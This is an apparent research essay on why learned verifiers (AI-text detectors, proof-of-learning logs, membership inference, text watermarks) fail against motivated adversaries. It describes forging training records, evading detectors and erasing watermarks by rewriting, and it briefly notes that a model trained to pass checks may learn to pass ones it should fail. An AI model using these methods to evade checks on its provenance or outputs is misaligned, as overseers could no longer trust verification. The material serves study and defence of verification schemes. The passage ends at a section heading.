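# Why verifiers built from learned models fail against motivated adversaries

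## What a verifier promises and what makes one learned

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claim. People now want to check many claims about artificial intelligence: that a company trained a model itself rather than copying it, that a student wrote an essay without a chatbot, that a picture is a real photograph, that a model did not learn from a certain novelist's books, or that a model's answer is not a lie. An honest party can seldom give a practical mathematical proof of any of these, so researchers have built verifiers using machine learning. Some train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. Others measure how trained models normally behave and check whether a given model fits the pattern. A learned verifier is one whose reliability rests on a trained classifier or a measured pattern of this kind, rather than on a proof.

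Learned verifiers have often done well in their designers' tests but badly once somebody had a reason to beat them. Cryptographic verifiers have a much better record, and the vocabulary for comparing the two comes from cryptography.

### Proofs and test scores

In that vocabulary, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence, which the verifier checks. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover with a true claim passes. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier rejects a false claim, except with very small probability, whatever a cheating prover does within stated limits. Completeness is usually easy to achieve, but soundness is hard because it has to cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

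A digital signature has both. The signer generates a matched pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and message belong together. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) considers an attacker who can ask the real signer to sign messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even a meaningless one. The paper proves that any general method of winning could also be used to split a large number into its prime factors. Forgery is therefore infeasible for an attacker with limited computing time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length), as long as factoring is too. The proof assumes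 nothing about which messages people sign, so it also covers unusual ones.

The stated limits of a security proof matter as much as the proof. In an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, a signature is a square root of the message modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. An attacker who only watches others get their messages signed cannot forge a signature on a message of their choice without factoring n. But an attacker who can request signatures can pick a random number x and ask for a signature on x². The signer returns some square root y, and about half the time the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes, which lets the attacker sign anything. Rabin's proof was correct, but it did not cover attackers who can get messages of their choice signed.

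This kind of soundness also depends on the underlying mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, and the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. A signature is therefore sound only if its mathematical assumptions hold, but people can write those assumptions down, attack them openly and replace them when they fail.

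Suppose a classifier that labels texts as human or machine-written scores 99% on a test set drawn by its designers. The score estimates how often the classifier is right on similar texts, but it is very weak evidence of how the classifier handles texts written to fool it. Random testing is poor at finding such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, while someone searching for it may find it in an afternoon. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) adds that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those of cryptography, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

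### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most learned verifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A detector of machine-written text, for instance, flags every essay that scores above the threshold. A false alarm is a flagged essay that a person wrote, and a miss is a machine-written essay that the detector lets through. A verifier's detection rate is the share of real cases (here, machine-written essays) that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases (here, essays written by people) that it flags. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls these the "true positive rate" and "false positive rate", the names common in the technical literature.

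Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

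A high AUROC can hide a useless detector. Imagine 1,000 machine-written essays and 1,000 human ones. Twenty of the human authors write such formulaic prose that their essays score higher than every machine essay, and the other 980 human essays score lower than every machine essay. A random machine essay then beats a random human essay 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. The counts at two thresholds look like this:

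| Threshold | Machine essays caught | Misses | False alarms | Human essays passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0% | 1% |
| Looser | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% |

A school that will tolerate ten false accusations per thousand honest students catches nobody with this detector. These numbers are contrived, and real curves are smoother, but real detectors can show the same gap. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) examines membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The simplest method relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on items they trained on. On a model that classified small photographs, this method was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet among the 1% of photographs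 that it marked most confidently as training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it detected none of the training data. The method was good at recognising photographs that were not in the training data, which its average score did not show.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical method that identifies 0.1% of the members without error and guesses about everybody else. Its AUROC is barely above 0.5, although the people it identifies have lost their privacy. *ImpMIA* (2025) compared two membership tests with AUROCs of about 0.81 and found that one caught far more members than the other at very low false-alarm rates. How low the false-alarm rate has to be depends on how rare the real cases are.

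False alarms are failures of completeness, and misses are failures of soundness. A measured miss rate does not guarantee soundness, because it covers only the cheats in the test set.

### Three senses of "learned"

AI-text detectors learn their decision rule through training. The designers supply examples of human and machine text, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until it scores the two differently. A watermark is a hidden signal that the maker of a generated text or image places in it to recognise it later, and the decoders for many image watermarks are learned in the same way. Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for instance to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Nobody writes the rule down in any of these cases, and its behaviour on kinds of input with few training examples is an unplanned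 result of training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to show that someone did the work of training a model. The prover logs the data used at each step and the model's parameters at regular intervals, and the verifier repeats some stretches of the run and compares the results with the log. Because the same computation gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, the verifier has to allow small discrepancies. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier sets the threshold above the error that honest repetition produces and far below the distance between separate training runs. Both distances come from measurements of ordinary training, so although the scheme needs no trained classifier, its verifier is learned in the sense that somebody calibrated its threshold on how trained models behave. Membership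 inference belongs in this category too. In the stronger test that Carlini and colleagues developed, the investigator trains comparison models with and without the disputed item and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Both methods rely on how models behave under ordinary training, but a cheat need not produce a model or a log that way.

Text watermarks are barely learned. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a watermarking program uses a secret key to tilt the choice. In a simple version, the key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the marked half changes from step to step. The holder of the key later counts the favoured words. An author who does not know the key should use them about half the time, so 200 words should contain about 100. A count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million such texts. If the text does not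 repeat itself much, the null distribution, meaning how the score would be spread if the accusation were false, can be calculated without a test set.

The comparison includes text watermarks because they help separate two possible causes of failure. A verifier may fail because training left errors in its decision rule that an attacker can find. It may also fail because the attacker can alter the evidence at will, however good the rule is. If attackers defeat both keyed watermarks and trained classifiers, learning cannot be the whole explanation.

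### The motivated adversary

A motivated adversary is someone who gains if the verifier errs and will work to make it err. A model in training can become one without anyone intending it, because training that rewards answers for passing a check favours any answer that passes, including those that should have failed.

Security researchers describe an adversary in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. What an attacker can do to a verifier depends on access and budget. A student with a machine-written essay wants one text to pass, may know only which detector the school uses, can perhaps run drafts through it, and has one evening. A company facing a copyright suit over its training data holds the model, the data and the records, and can pay a team for months. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system and black-box if the attacker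 knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since recent ones on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers do not always need mathematics either. A study that NIST cites found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and their creators had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

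The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues invokes Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer assumes that the adversary knows everything about the system except some small secret. That secret should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. A watermark key is easy enough to replace, but a trained classifier's decision rule is a much worse secret to rely on, since replacing it means training another classifier and every answer the classifier gives leaks a little of the rule.

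The best-known tool against classifiers is the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, takes a picture of a handwritten 7 and changes each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People still see a 7, but a simple classifier labels the picture a 0. The changes look like random noise, but they are calculated. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, then adjust all the pixels slightly and repeat. A test set estimates the average error L(f(x), y) of a classifier f over inputs x with true labels y. The attacker cares about the largest error L(f(x′), y) over all inputs x′ within some distance ε of x, which can be large even when the average is small.

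A verifier's designers can test for this only by seriously trying to break it themselves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Older attacks can fail against a new defence simply because they weren't designed for it, so their failure is little evidence that the defence is secure. Seven years later, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's work to protect its Gemini models, observed that many academic evaluations still rely on attacks that are not adaptive.

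Carlini describes a paper, accepted at a leading security conference, that reported over 60% accuracy for a defence recognising digits when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The test attack must therefore have been weak. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the accuracy fell to zero. The designers repaired the defence twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

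### Forging, erasing and denying

Adversaries also differ in what they want the verifier to get wrong. Some forge evidence, and a successful forgery is called a spoof. In proof-of-learning, a spoof is a training log that passes the check although its maker did less work than honest training requires. Jia and colleagues assume that such a forger has the model's parameters and the full training data, and lacks only the random choices made during the original run. A forger can also target an innocent company by putting its watermark on text that its model never generated, which produces a false alarm.

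Other adversaries erase evidence instead of forging it. A student, for example, might reword a chatbot's essay until the detector passes it. This is often easier than forgery, because the adversary can stop at the first version that gets through.

An adversary may also dispute a verifier's correct answer. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, considered a model owner whom a membership test has correctly accused of training on a certain item. The owner responds with a false training log, made by replacing each batch of data that contained the item with a batch that lacks it but would have changed the model's parameters in almost the same way. The match is never exact, but proof-of-learning allows small discrepancies because honest provers use different hardware, and the false log stays within that allowance. Kong and colleagues produced valid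 logs for at least 98.8% of the training items in a standard set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. They could not do so for outliers, items so unlike the rest of the data that no other batch would have had the same effect on the model.

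## Proof-of-learning and forged training records

The allowance for small discrepancies that lets a model owner deny having trained on an item also lets a thief claim to have trained a stolen model. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning partly for disputes over stolen models. A thief has the model's final parameters, or weights, but not its training history, so a record of that history should identify the real trainer. A company that pays someone else to train a model can also use the scheme to check that they did the work. In both cases, the designers wanted forging a record to take at least as much computation as honest training. They could not prove that it does, and relied on experiments in which several kinds of forgery gave the cheat no advantage.

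### How the protocol works

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The trainer starts from random weights W₀, draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on that batch. The trainer adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats with another batch. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. One pass through all the data is an epoch.

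The prover keeps a log throughout. For every step it lists which data items went into the batch, together with a signature of them, in practice a cryptographic hash: a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Every k steps the prover also saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights. Saving one at every step would take too much storage. The log also states the model's architecture, the learning rate and the other settings. The verifier then works through it as follows:

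1. Test whether W₀ looks like a random draw from the stated starting distribution. If the prover began with an existing model, that model needs a proof-of-learning of its own.
2. In each epoch, measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and pick out the Q largest updates, meaning the pairs that lie furthest apart.
3. For each of these pairs, check the data against the signatures, load the earlier checkpoint Wₜ, and repeat the k logged training steps to obtain W′ₜ₊ₖ.
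4. Reject the log if the distance between W′ₜ₊ₖ and the logged Wₜ₊ₖ exceeds a threshold δ for any pair.

Checking only Q updates per epoch saves computation. The designers chose the largest updates because they expected false logs to contain unusual jumps. For example, a thief who trains a model for a while and then appends the stolen weights leaves a large jump between the last trained weights and the stolen ones.

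The threshold δ must be above zero because computers round after each operation, so the grouping of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips and software libraries group the numbers differently. An honest replay therefore ends at slightly different weights, and the gap tends to grow with k because each step starts from the result of the last.

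Jia and colleagues allow δ to fall anywhere between honest replay error and the distance between separate training runs, which is a wide range. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Congyu Fang and all seven designers of the original scheme trained the same small image classifier repeatedly with different random choices. The finished models were about 71 units apart, while each was about 55 units from the point where all weights are zero. δ is usually expressed as a fraction of the distance between runs, so δ = 0.008 means that a replay may miss by up to 0.8% of that distance.

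### Data made to fit the checkpoints

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, describe an attack in which a thief invents the checkpoints first and then alters the training data until the data seem to produce them. The method resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the thief adjusts a batch of images until training on it turns one chosen set of weights into another. The attack stays within Jia and colleagues' threat model, which allows an adversary to modify the training data.

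In the simplest version, Attack I, the thief trains honestly for a short time from random weights and then looks for one altered batch that moves the model the rest of the way to the stolen weights. This would take very little computation if the thief could find such a batch, but Zhang and colleagues warned that the search sometimes fails to converge. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either, and they report that neither team has a working example. They suggest that altered pictures can produce only a tiny share of all possible updates, because a picture in their data has 3,072 pixel values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to their smaller model has 270,000 components that can take any value. This is an intuition, not a proof, since a batch of 128 pictures has 393,216 pixel values, more than the model has weights.

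Attack II requires much less of the data. The thief places neighbouring checkpoints closer together than δ and alters each batch so that training on it barely moves the weights. A replay then ends almost where it began, which is within δ of the next checkpoint. The starting weights W₀ must look random but lie as close as possible to the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw one random value per weight and assign the values by size, putting the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on down. The values are still a random sample, so they pass a test of their distribution.

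Attack II works only if δ, the error allowed in a replay, is large enough. Training software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so even a batch that the model predicts perfectly moves the weights a little. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint interval of k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which allows a replay error of a tenth of the distance between separate runs. Fang and colleagues object that the verifier should choose k, rather than the thief. When they cut k and δ tenfold, the attack no longer converged, so a verifier could stop it by requiring more frequent checkpoints.

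### Two cheaper forgeries

Fang and colleagues then built two attacks that need no altered data. They tested both attacks in the original paper's set-up, which trains a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, each for 200 epochs in batches of 128. These datasets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

The infinitesimal update attack exploits the fixed threshold δ. The thief draws a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights, places checkpoints along it at intervals much shorter than δ, and records a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays an interval, the weights hardly move whatever the data are, so the result lies within δ of the next checkpoint. The verifier can therefore replay every interval and still accept a log of training that never happened. With δ = 0.008, the replay error of the forged logs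 stayed well below the threshold at every step on both datasets.

Lowering δ does not solve the problem, because the verifier cannot set it below the hardware noise in honest runs without raising false alarms, while the thief can always add checkpoints to shorten the gaps. At δ = 0.008, the thief needs only a little over 125 intervals to cover a distance as great as the one between two separate runs. An honest run in this set-up has about 78,000 steps, so its log would have about 780 intervals even with only one checkpoint per 100 steps.

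The other attack exploits the fact that the verifier checks only the Q largest updates. At the start of each epoch, the thief trains for Q genuine intervals with a large learning rate, which changes the weights a lot. The epoch's remaining checkpoints lie on a straight line back towards the stolen model, with gaps smaller than the genuine updates. The verifier therefore replays only the genuine training. With Q = 5, the verifier never selected an invalid update on either dataset. A verifier who checked more updates than the thief expected would have found one.

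Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the model on its input. Calculating a gradient takes about three forward passes and accounts for most of the computation in an honest training step. Attack II also has to differentiate the gradient, which takes about 40 more, and it repeats the whole calculation n times to optimise each batch. The table gives the computation needed for each interval between checkpoints, with an example for k = 10, n = 10, Q = 5 and s = 391 steps per epoch.

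| Method | Forward passes per interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | about 3k | 30 |
| Attack II | at least (43n + 1)k | 4,310 |
| Infinitesimal updates | at most about 1 | 1 |
| Genuine large updates as decoys | about 3kQ/s + 1 | 1.4 |

Attack II takes more computation per interval than honest training, so it saves computation only if the forged log is far shorter than an honest one. The two newer attacks take less computation than honest training even when the forged log is as long as an honest one.

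### What nobody can yet prove

A fixed tolerance that suits a long update is far too generous for a tiny one, so Fang and colleagues propose to scale it. Let g be the change in the weights that the log shows over an interval, and g′ the change that the verifier's replay produces. The verifier accepts the interval only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and α is a constant, which they set to 1. If the replay hardly moves, the right-hand side is almost zero and the infinitesimal forgery fails. The rule also restricts direction. With α = 1, the difference between g and g′ is the shortest side of the triangle that they form, so the angle between them must be below 60 degrees.

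In tests on both datasets, this rule rejected the infinitesimal attack and Attack II. In five runs, it never rejected an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Fang and colleagues say it stops all known attacks, but they tested it only on forgeries that exploit a fixed δ. The decoy attack should still work if the verifier replays only the largest updates, because those updates are genuine and pass any threshold that honest training passes.

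They also prove that for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, there is a best threshold, which is the smallest tolerance that accepts that share. But the proof gives no way to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. It is also unknown whether a forger could beat a verifier who had the best threshold.

Sampling raises a similar problem. Checking part of a log is as good as checking all of it only if every log with an invalid update also has one in the part checked. Nobody knows how to choose such a part, or what makes some updates more informative about a training run than others. Selecting updates by size alone is evidently not enough.

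The hardest open question is whether knowing a model's final weights makes it cheaper to produce a fully valid log, one in which every update is real training. The forgeries described so far all contain updates that honest training could not have produced, so they do not answer it. Fang and colleagues looked for cheap valid logs and found none:

- They tried to steer a fresh model towards the stolen one by choosing the order of the training data. No single example in the dataset moved the fresh model closer, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
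- They tried to synthesise training data that would lead to the stolen weights. Progress towards those weights tended to make the training error worse, and the reverse.
- They gave the thief control over the rule for updating weights, which the protocol does not allow. The model drew nearer to its target but was still far away after as much computation as honest training takes.

These results are encouraging for the original idea, but three failed attempts don't prove that no low-compute method exists. Fang and colleagues conclude that provably robust proof-of-learning will not be possible without a better theory of how neural networks train.

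### Judging a log without replaying it

Replay requires the training data, which owners often cannot hand over, so some researchers have looked for signs of honest training in the log's statistics alone. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues broke a 2023 scheme that checked six properties of the sequence of checkpoints. Their forger starts from the stolen model and trains it backwards, using wrong labels and an extra pull towards the owner's random starting weights, then presents the sequence in reverse order. The researchers saved checkpoints every five epochs, as an owner short of storage might, whereas the scheme's designers had assumed one per epoch. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the honest and forged logs then had identical values on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest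 distance between successive checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in honest logs, but it was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one.

Forged training records can also evade checks on gradient statistics. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) simulated a scientist who stops training early and fills in the rest of the record by copying the statistics of the last genuine epoch and adding a little noise. Three anomaly detectors distinguished these records from honest ones with an AUROC of at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. One of the same detectors reached 0.98 or more on two types of model when the scientist had corrupted the training labels instead. The fabricated records are hard to detect from gradient statistics alone because those statistics are copied from real training.

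Chang and colleagues propose a fix that still keeps the training data private. The verifier takes the checkpoints and the training program and searches for a small synthetic dataset that would move the model along the same path. It then trains new models on the synthetic data and tests them on real examples. Checkpoints from honest training carry information about the real data, so training on the synthetic data should help the new models on this test. A forger who steered the model directly towards the stolen weights leaves less of this information in the checkpoints.

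Chang and colleagues tried four attacks, which produced seven forged logs for each of six combinations of model and dataset. When the synthetic dataset was large enough, models trained on the honest log's synthetic data were always more accurate than those trained on a forged log's. They were only 1.07 times as accurate as those from the best forgery for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but 1.41 times as accurate for the largest model on CIFAR-100. The researchers take the larger margin as a good sign for commercial systems, though they have not tested language models. With only 100 synthetic images, a forged log did better than the honest one on several models.

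This approach assumes that a forged log carries less information about the real data than an honest one does, and no longer assumes that replay error separates the two. The supporting theorem also assumes that nobody can find data that make a training step produce a chosen result with less computation than the step takes. Whether this holds is part of what Fang and colleagues left open. The scheme ranks rival claimants and picks the best, so it cannot reject a lone thief when the real owner does not come forward. The tests used attacks designed for other schemes, so nobody has yet tried an adaptive attack on this one.

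### Committing first and checking at random

A verifier can defeat the decoy attack by choosing at random which intervals to replay, once the prover can no longer change the log. The prover first publishes a commitment, a single hash of all the checkpoints, and then a public source of randomness selects the intervals. If a share f of the intervals is fabricated and the verifier replays m of them, the log goes undetected with probability at most (1 − f)ᵐ, as long as every fabricated interval fails its replay. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with m = 10. With 10% of the run fabricated, the formula gives a 35% chance that the log goes undetected, and they measured 31–49% depending on the type of model. With half the run fabricated, no logs went undetected. To catch 95% of logs that are 10% fabricated, a verifier needs 29 replays.

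Whether a forged interval fails the replay still depends on the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved, much as the scaled threshold does, so an interval whose logged weights never move has an error of exactly 1. For one type of image classifier, however, honest replays were so noisy that the calibrated tolerance reached 0.84. One partly fabricated interval passed because its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 in that run. They tested only small models, of up to 500,000 parameters, and did not test a forger who designs a log to survive replay.

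*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to protect companies that hire an outside provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on new data. The company publishes the starting model, data, batch order, learning rate and random seeds in advance. After training, the provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee replays a random sample of the intervals between them. Neighbouring intervals share a checkpoint, and the first and last checkpoints must match the starting and delivered models, which prevents the provider from stitching together pieces of different runs.

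Fixing the settings in advance rules out the infinitesimal attack, because the provider no longer chooses the learning rate. But it changes the question from who trained a model to whether the provider followed instructions. In a dispute over a stolen model, the two sides may not have agreed on any instructions beforehand.

OVIG also compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between weights. The committee calculates the gradient at the end of its own replay and at the provider's checkpoint, using the same batch, and compares the two number by number. A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights, so the committee checks the differences percentile by percentile. The limits on these differences are set by taking the values from honest replays on ten kinds of graphics processor and multiplying them by three as a safety margin.

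In tests, OVIG caught every interval in which the provider had skipped part of a batch, reused an old gradient, cut numerical precision or altered the inputs. Su and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which the provider adds a small push to each update to change particular predictions. The push is as large as it can be without failing the check. They targeted predictions that the model was already close to getting wrong. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, and all of them in two other models. With OVIG, it changed none. The table shows the attack's success against a check based on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning.

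| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals accumulate more noise even in honest training, so the distance check needs a looser tolerance, and the attacker uses all of it. Proof-of-training-data, a related scheme, did worse. Models tend to fit recent training examples unusually well, and the scheme treats this as evidence that a model trained on the declared data. The attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded against it 86% of the time, as often as with no check. The provider had trained on the declared data and only added something to each update, so evidence that the model had seen the data could not reveal the tampering.

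OVIG's zero is a strong result against this attack, but the attack lasted only 100 training steps, and Su and colleagues estimate what their system would require for runs of a million steps. They also leave attacks on the optimiser's internal state out of scope. The optimiser is the program that turns gradients into updates, and it often carries information from earlier steps.

False alarms could matter more in practice. Before the safety factor was applied, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed the check. Even with it, limits calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of intervals from another. In one of the settings that Su and colleagues recommend, the committee opens 25 of 500 intervals, and a single failure costs the provider the fee and some or all of a deposit. If false alarms occurred independently at the 1.1% rate, about 24% of honest providers would fail the audit. A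 company would therefore be wise to recalibrate for each new dataset.

Auditing in that setting adds 14.3% to the computation of training, not counting calibration. The overhead is low because the audit opens only 5% of the intervals, so a provider who tampers with just one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. OVIG relies on the deposit to deter such tampering, and Su and colleagues calculate that about $493 would be enough in their example. Only a much larger deposit would deter someone with a lot to gain from planting a hidden fault. OVIG no longer depends on the assumption that the largest updates reveal a cheat or that one distance captures all tampering, but it does depend on honest calibration, an honest majority on the committee and providers who respond to money.

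*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on economics but does not use replay. The trainer divides the run into stages and trains a hidden signal into the model's weights in each one. Each signal depends on a hash of the weights from the previous stage, so the signals form a chain. The verifier reads the signals without seeing any training data, at 1.5–10% of the cost of earlier methods. In their tests, forging a chain cost 1.1 to 4 times as much as honest training. At the lower figure, a forger who cut the cost by a tenth would pay less than an honest trainer. The scheme therefore assumes that nobody will find a slightly cheaper forgery than the two kinds its designers tried. It also assumes that marketplaces refuse to sell models without a valid signal.

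### Doing without a tolerance

Other repairs remove the tolerance, but simply demanding an exact match does not work on ordinary hardware. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that compares hashes of the replayed and logged weights. A hash changes completely if one digit differs, so the scheme avoids missed forgeries but rejects honest logs because of normal rounding noise.

Deterministic replay removes the noise before the verifier compares checkpoints. In one version, the provider records how its hardware rounded the results of its calculations, and the verifier rounds in the same way. An honest replay then matches the log exactly, so δ can be zero. The infinitesimal forgery fails because its checkpoints do not exactly match the replayed weights. Su and colleagues estimate that this method needs 4.75 times OVIG's extra computation and 1,149 times its storage, or about 52 TiB for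 a million steps of fine-tuning, compared with 46 GiB for OVIG. OVIG is their own system, but they give a good reason for the gap: the record has to cover rounding throughout the model even when the provider trains only a small part of it. Deterministic replay therefore avoids having to assume how large honest noise can be, but it requires both sides to control their calculations closely. It does not settle whether a thief could produce a valid log with little computation.

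Zero-knowledge proofs of training come closest to the soundness of a digital signature. The prover commits to the data and the weights, then produces a proof that each training step followed the stated rule. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the training or seeing either the data or the weights. If the underlying cryptography is secure, a false step has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier does not need to allow for hardware noise, because the proof covers an exactly specified calculation.

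The obstacle is the time and memory that proofs require. According to Deng and colleagues, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes and hundreds of gigabytes of memory for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, with only 16 images per batch. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take more than three months. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs for language models, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, with a final check that takes less than a fifth of a second. The method covers only fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains small additional matrices, and it simplifies some of the arithmetic to make proving easier. If these figures hold up, proofs are becoming practical for light fine-tuning, but the results give little indication of how much time and memory it would take to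 prove a large model's training from scratch.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the prover applied the stated rule to the committed data. It does not show that the data are what the prover says they are, that the prover had a right to use them, or who trained the model first. To prove they were first, the owner also needs a reliable timestamp, which Jia and colleagues had already included in their protocol so that a thief could not later submit a copy of the owner's log.

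Checking a training run with trusted hardware takes less work than replaying the run or constructing a mathematical proof. A processor runs the training program in an isolated area and signs a statement of which code it ran. The verifier has to trust the chip's isolation and the system that certifies its signing key. Su and colleagues point to recent work in which AI programs on trusted hardware remained vulnerable to attacks through the chip's internal workings or the host computer. Akgül and colleagues add that trusted hardware cannot by itself resolve a dispute over which data went into the training, and propose combining it with cryptographic proofs and records of the data's origin.

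## Watermarks in AI-generated text

Proof-of-learning needs a tolerance because nobody can calculate in advance how much honest replays will differ. Text watermarks don't have this problem with false alarms, because the false alarm rate can be calculated from the random choice of the key. The rate of missed watermarks is harder to predict because it depends on what people do to the text afterwards.

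### The green-list test

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple watermark that favours half of the vocabulary at each step. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, the model scores every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermarking program hashes a key with the last few tokens, uses the result to label half of the vocabulary green and the rest red, and adds a fixed amount to every green token's score.

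Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "overcast" (green) or "grey" (red), it now writes "overcast" 88% of the time. If the green word had only a 1% chance, its chance rises to about 7%. The watermark therefore works mainly where several tokens were about equally likely, and leaves little trace in code, formulas or statements of fact. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice.

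The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recolours the vocabulary at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. For 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens has z = 5.7, which is far too high to put down to luck. Now suppose that somebody rewrites the text and only 112 tokens are green. The score falls to z = 1.7, which about one unmarked text in 20 would reach. A detector that flags only texts above z = 4, for a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000, lets the rewritten text through.

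The false-alarm calculation requires no assumptions about how people write. A person might easily write like a chatbot but, as Goedecke notes in an explainer on Claude's watermark, is far less likely to reproduce a watermark by accident. Repetition is the main exception, because a phrase that occurs ten times gets the same colours each time. A well-designed detector therefore counts it once.

Rewriting weakens the watermark because each new token has only an even chance of being green and also changes the colours at the next few positions, where the hash includes it. If the hash covers the previous three tokens, a token keeps its mark only if it and the three before it are all unchanged. When an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 0.75⁴, or 32%, keep their marks, and the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 113. If the hash covers only one previous token,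 56% keep their marks and the count falls to about 122. Longer texts with the same share of green tokens are easier to detect, since z grows with the square root of T. A text that is 56% green, as in the three-token example, would reach z = 4 at about 1,100 tokens.

This arithmetic predicts the miss rate for a given amount of random editing. It puts no upper bound on the miss rate a motivated adversary can achieve, because the adversary chooses which words to change and when to stop.

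### SynthID-Text and its tournament

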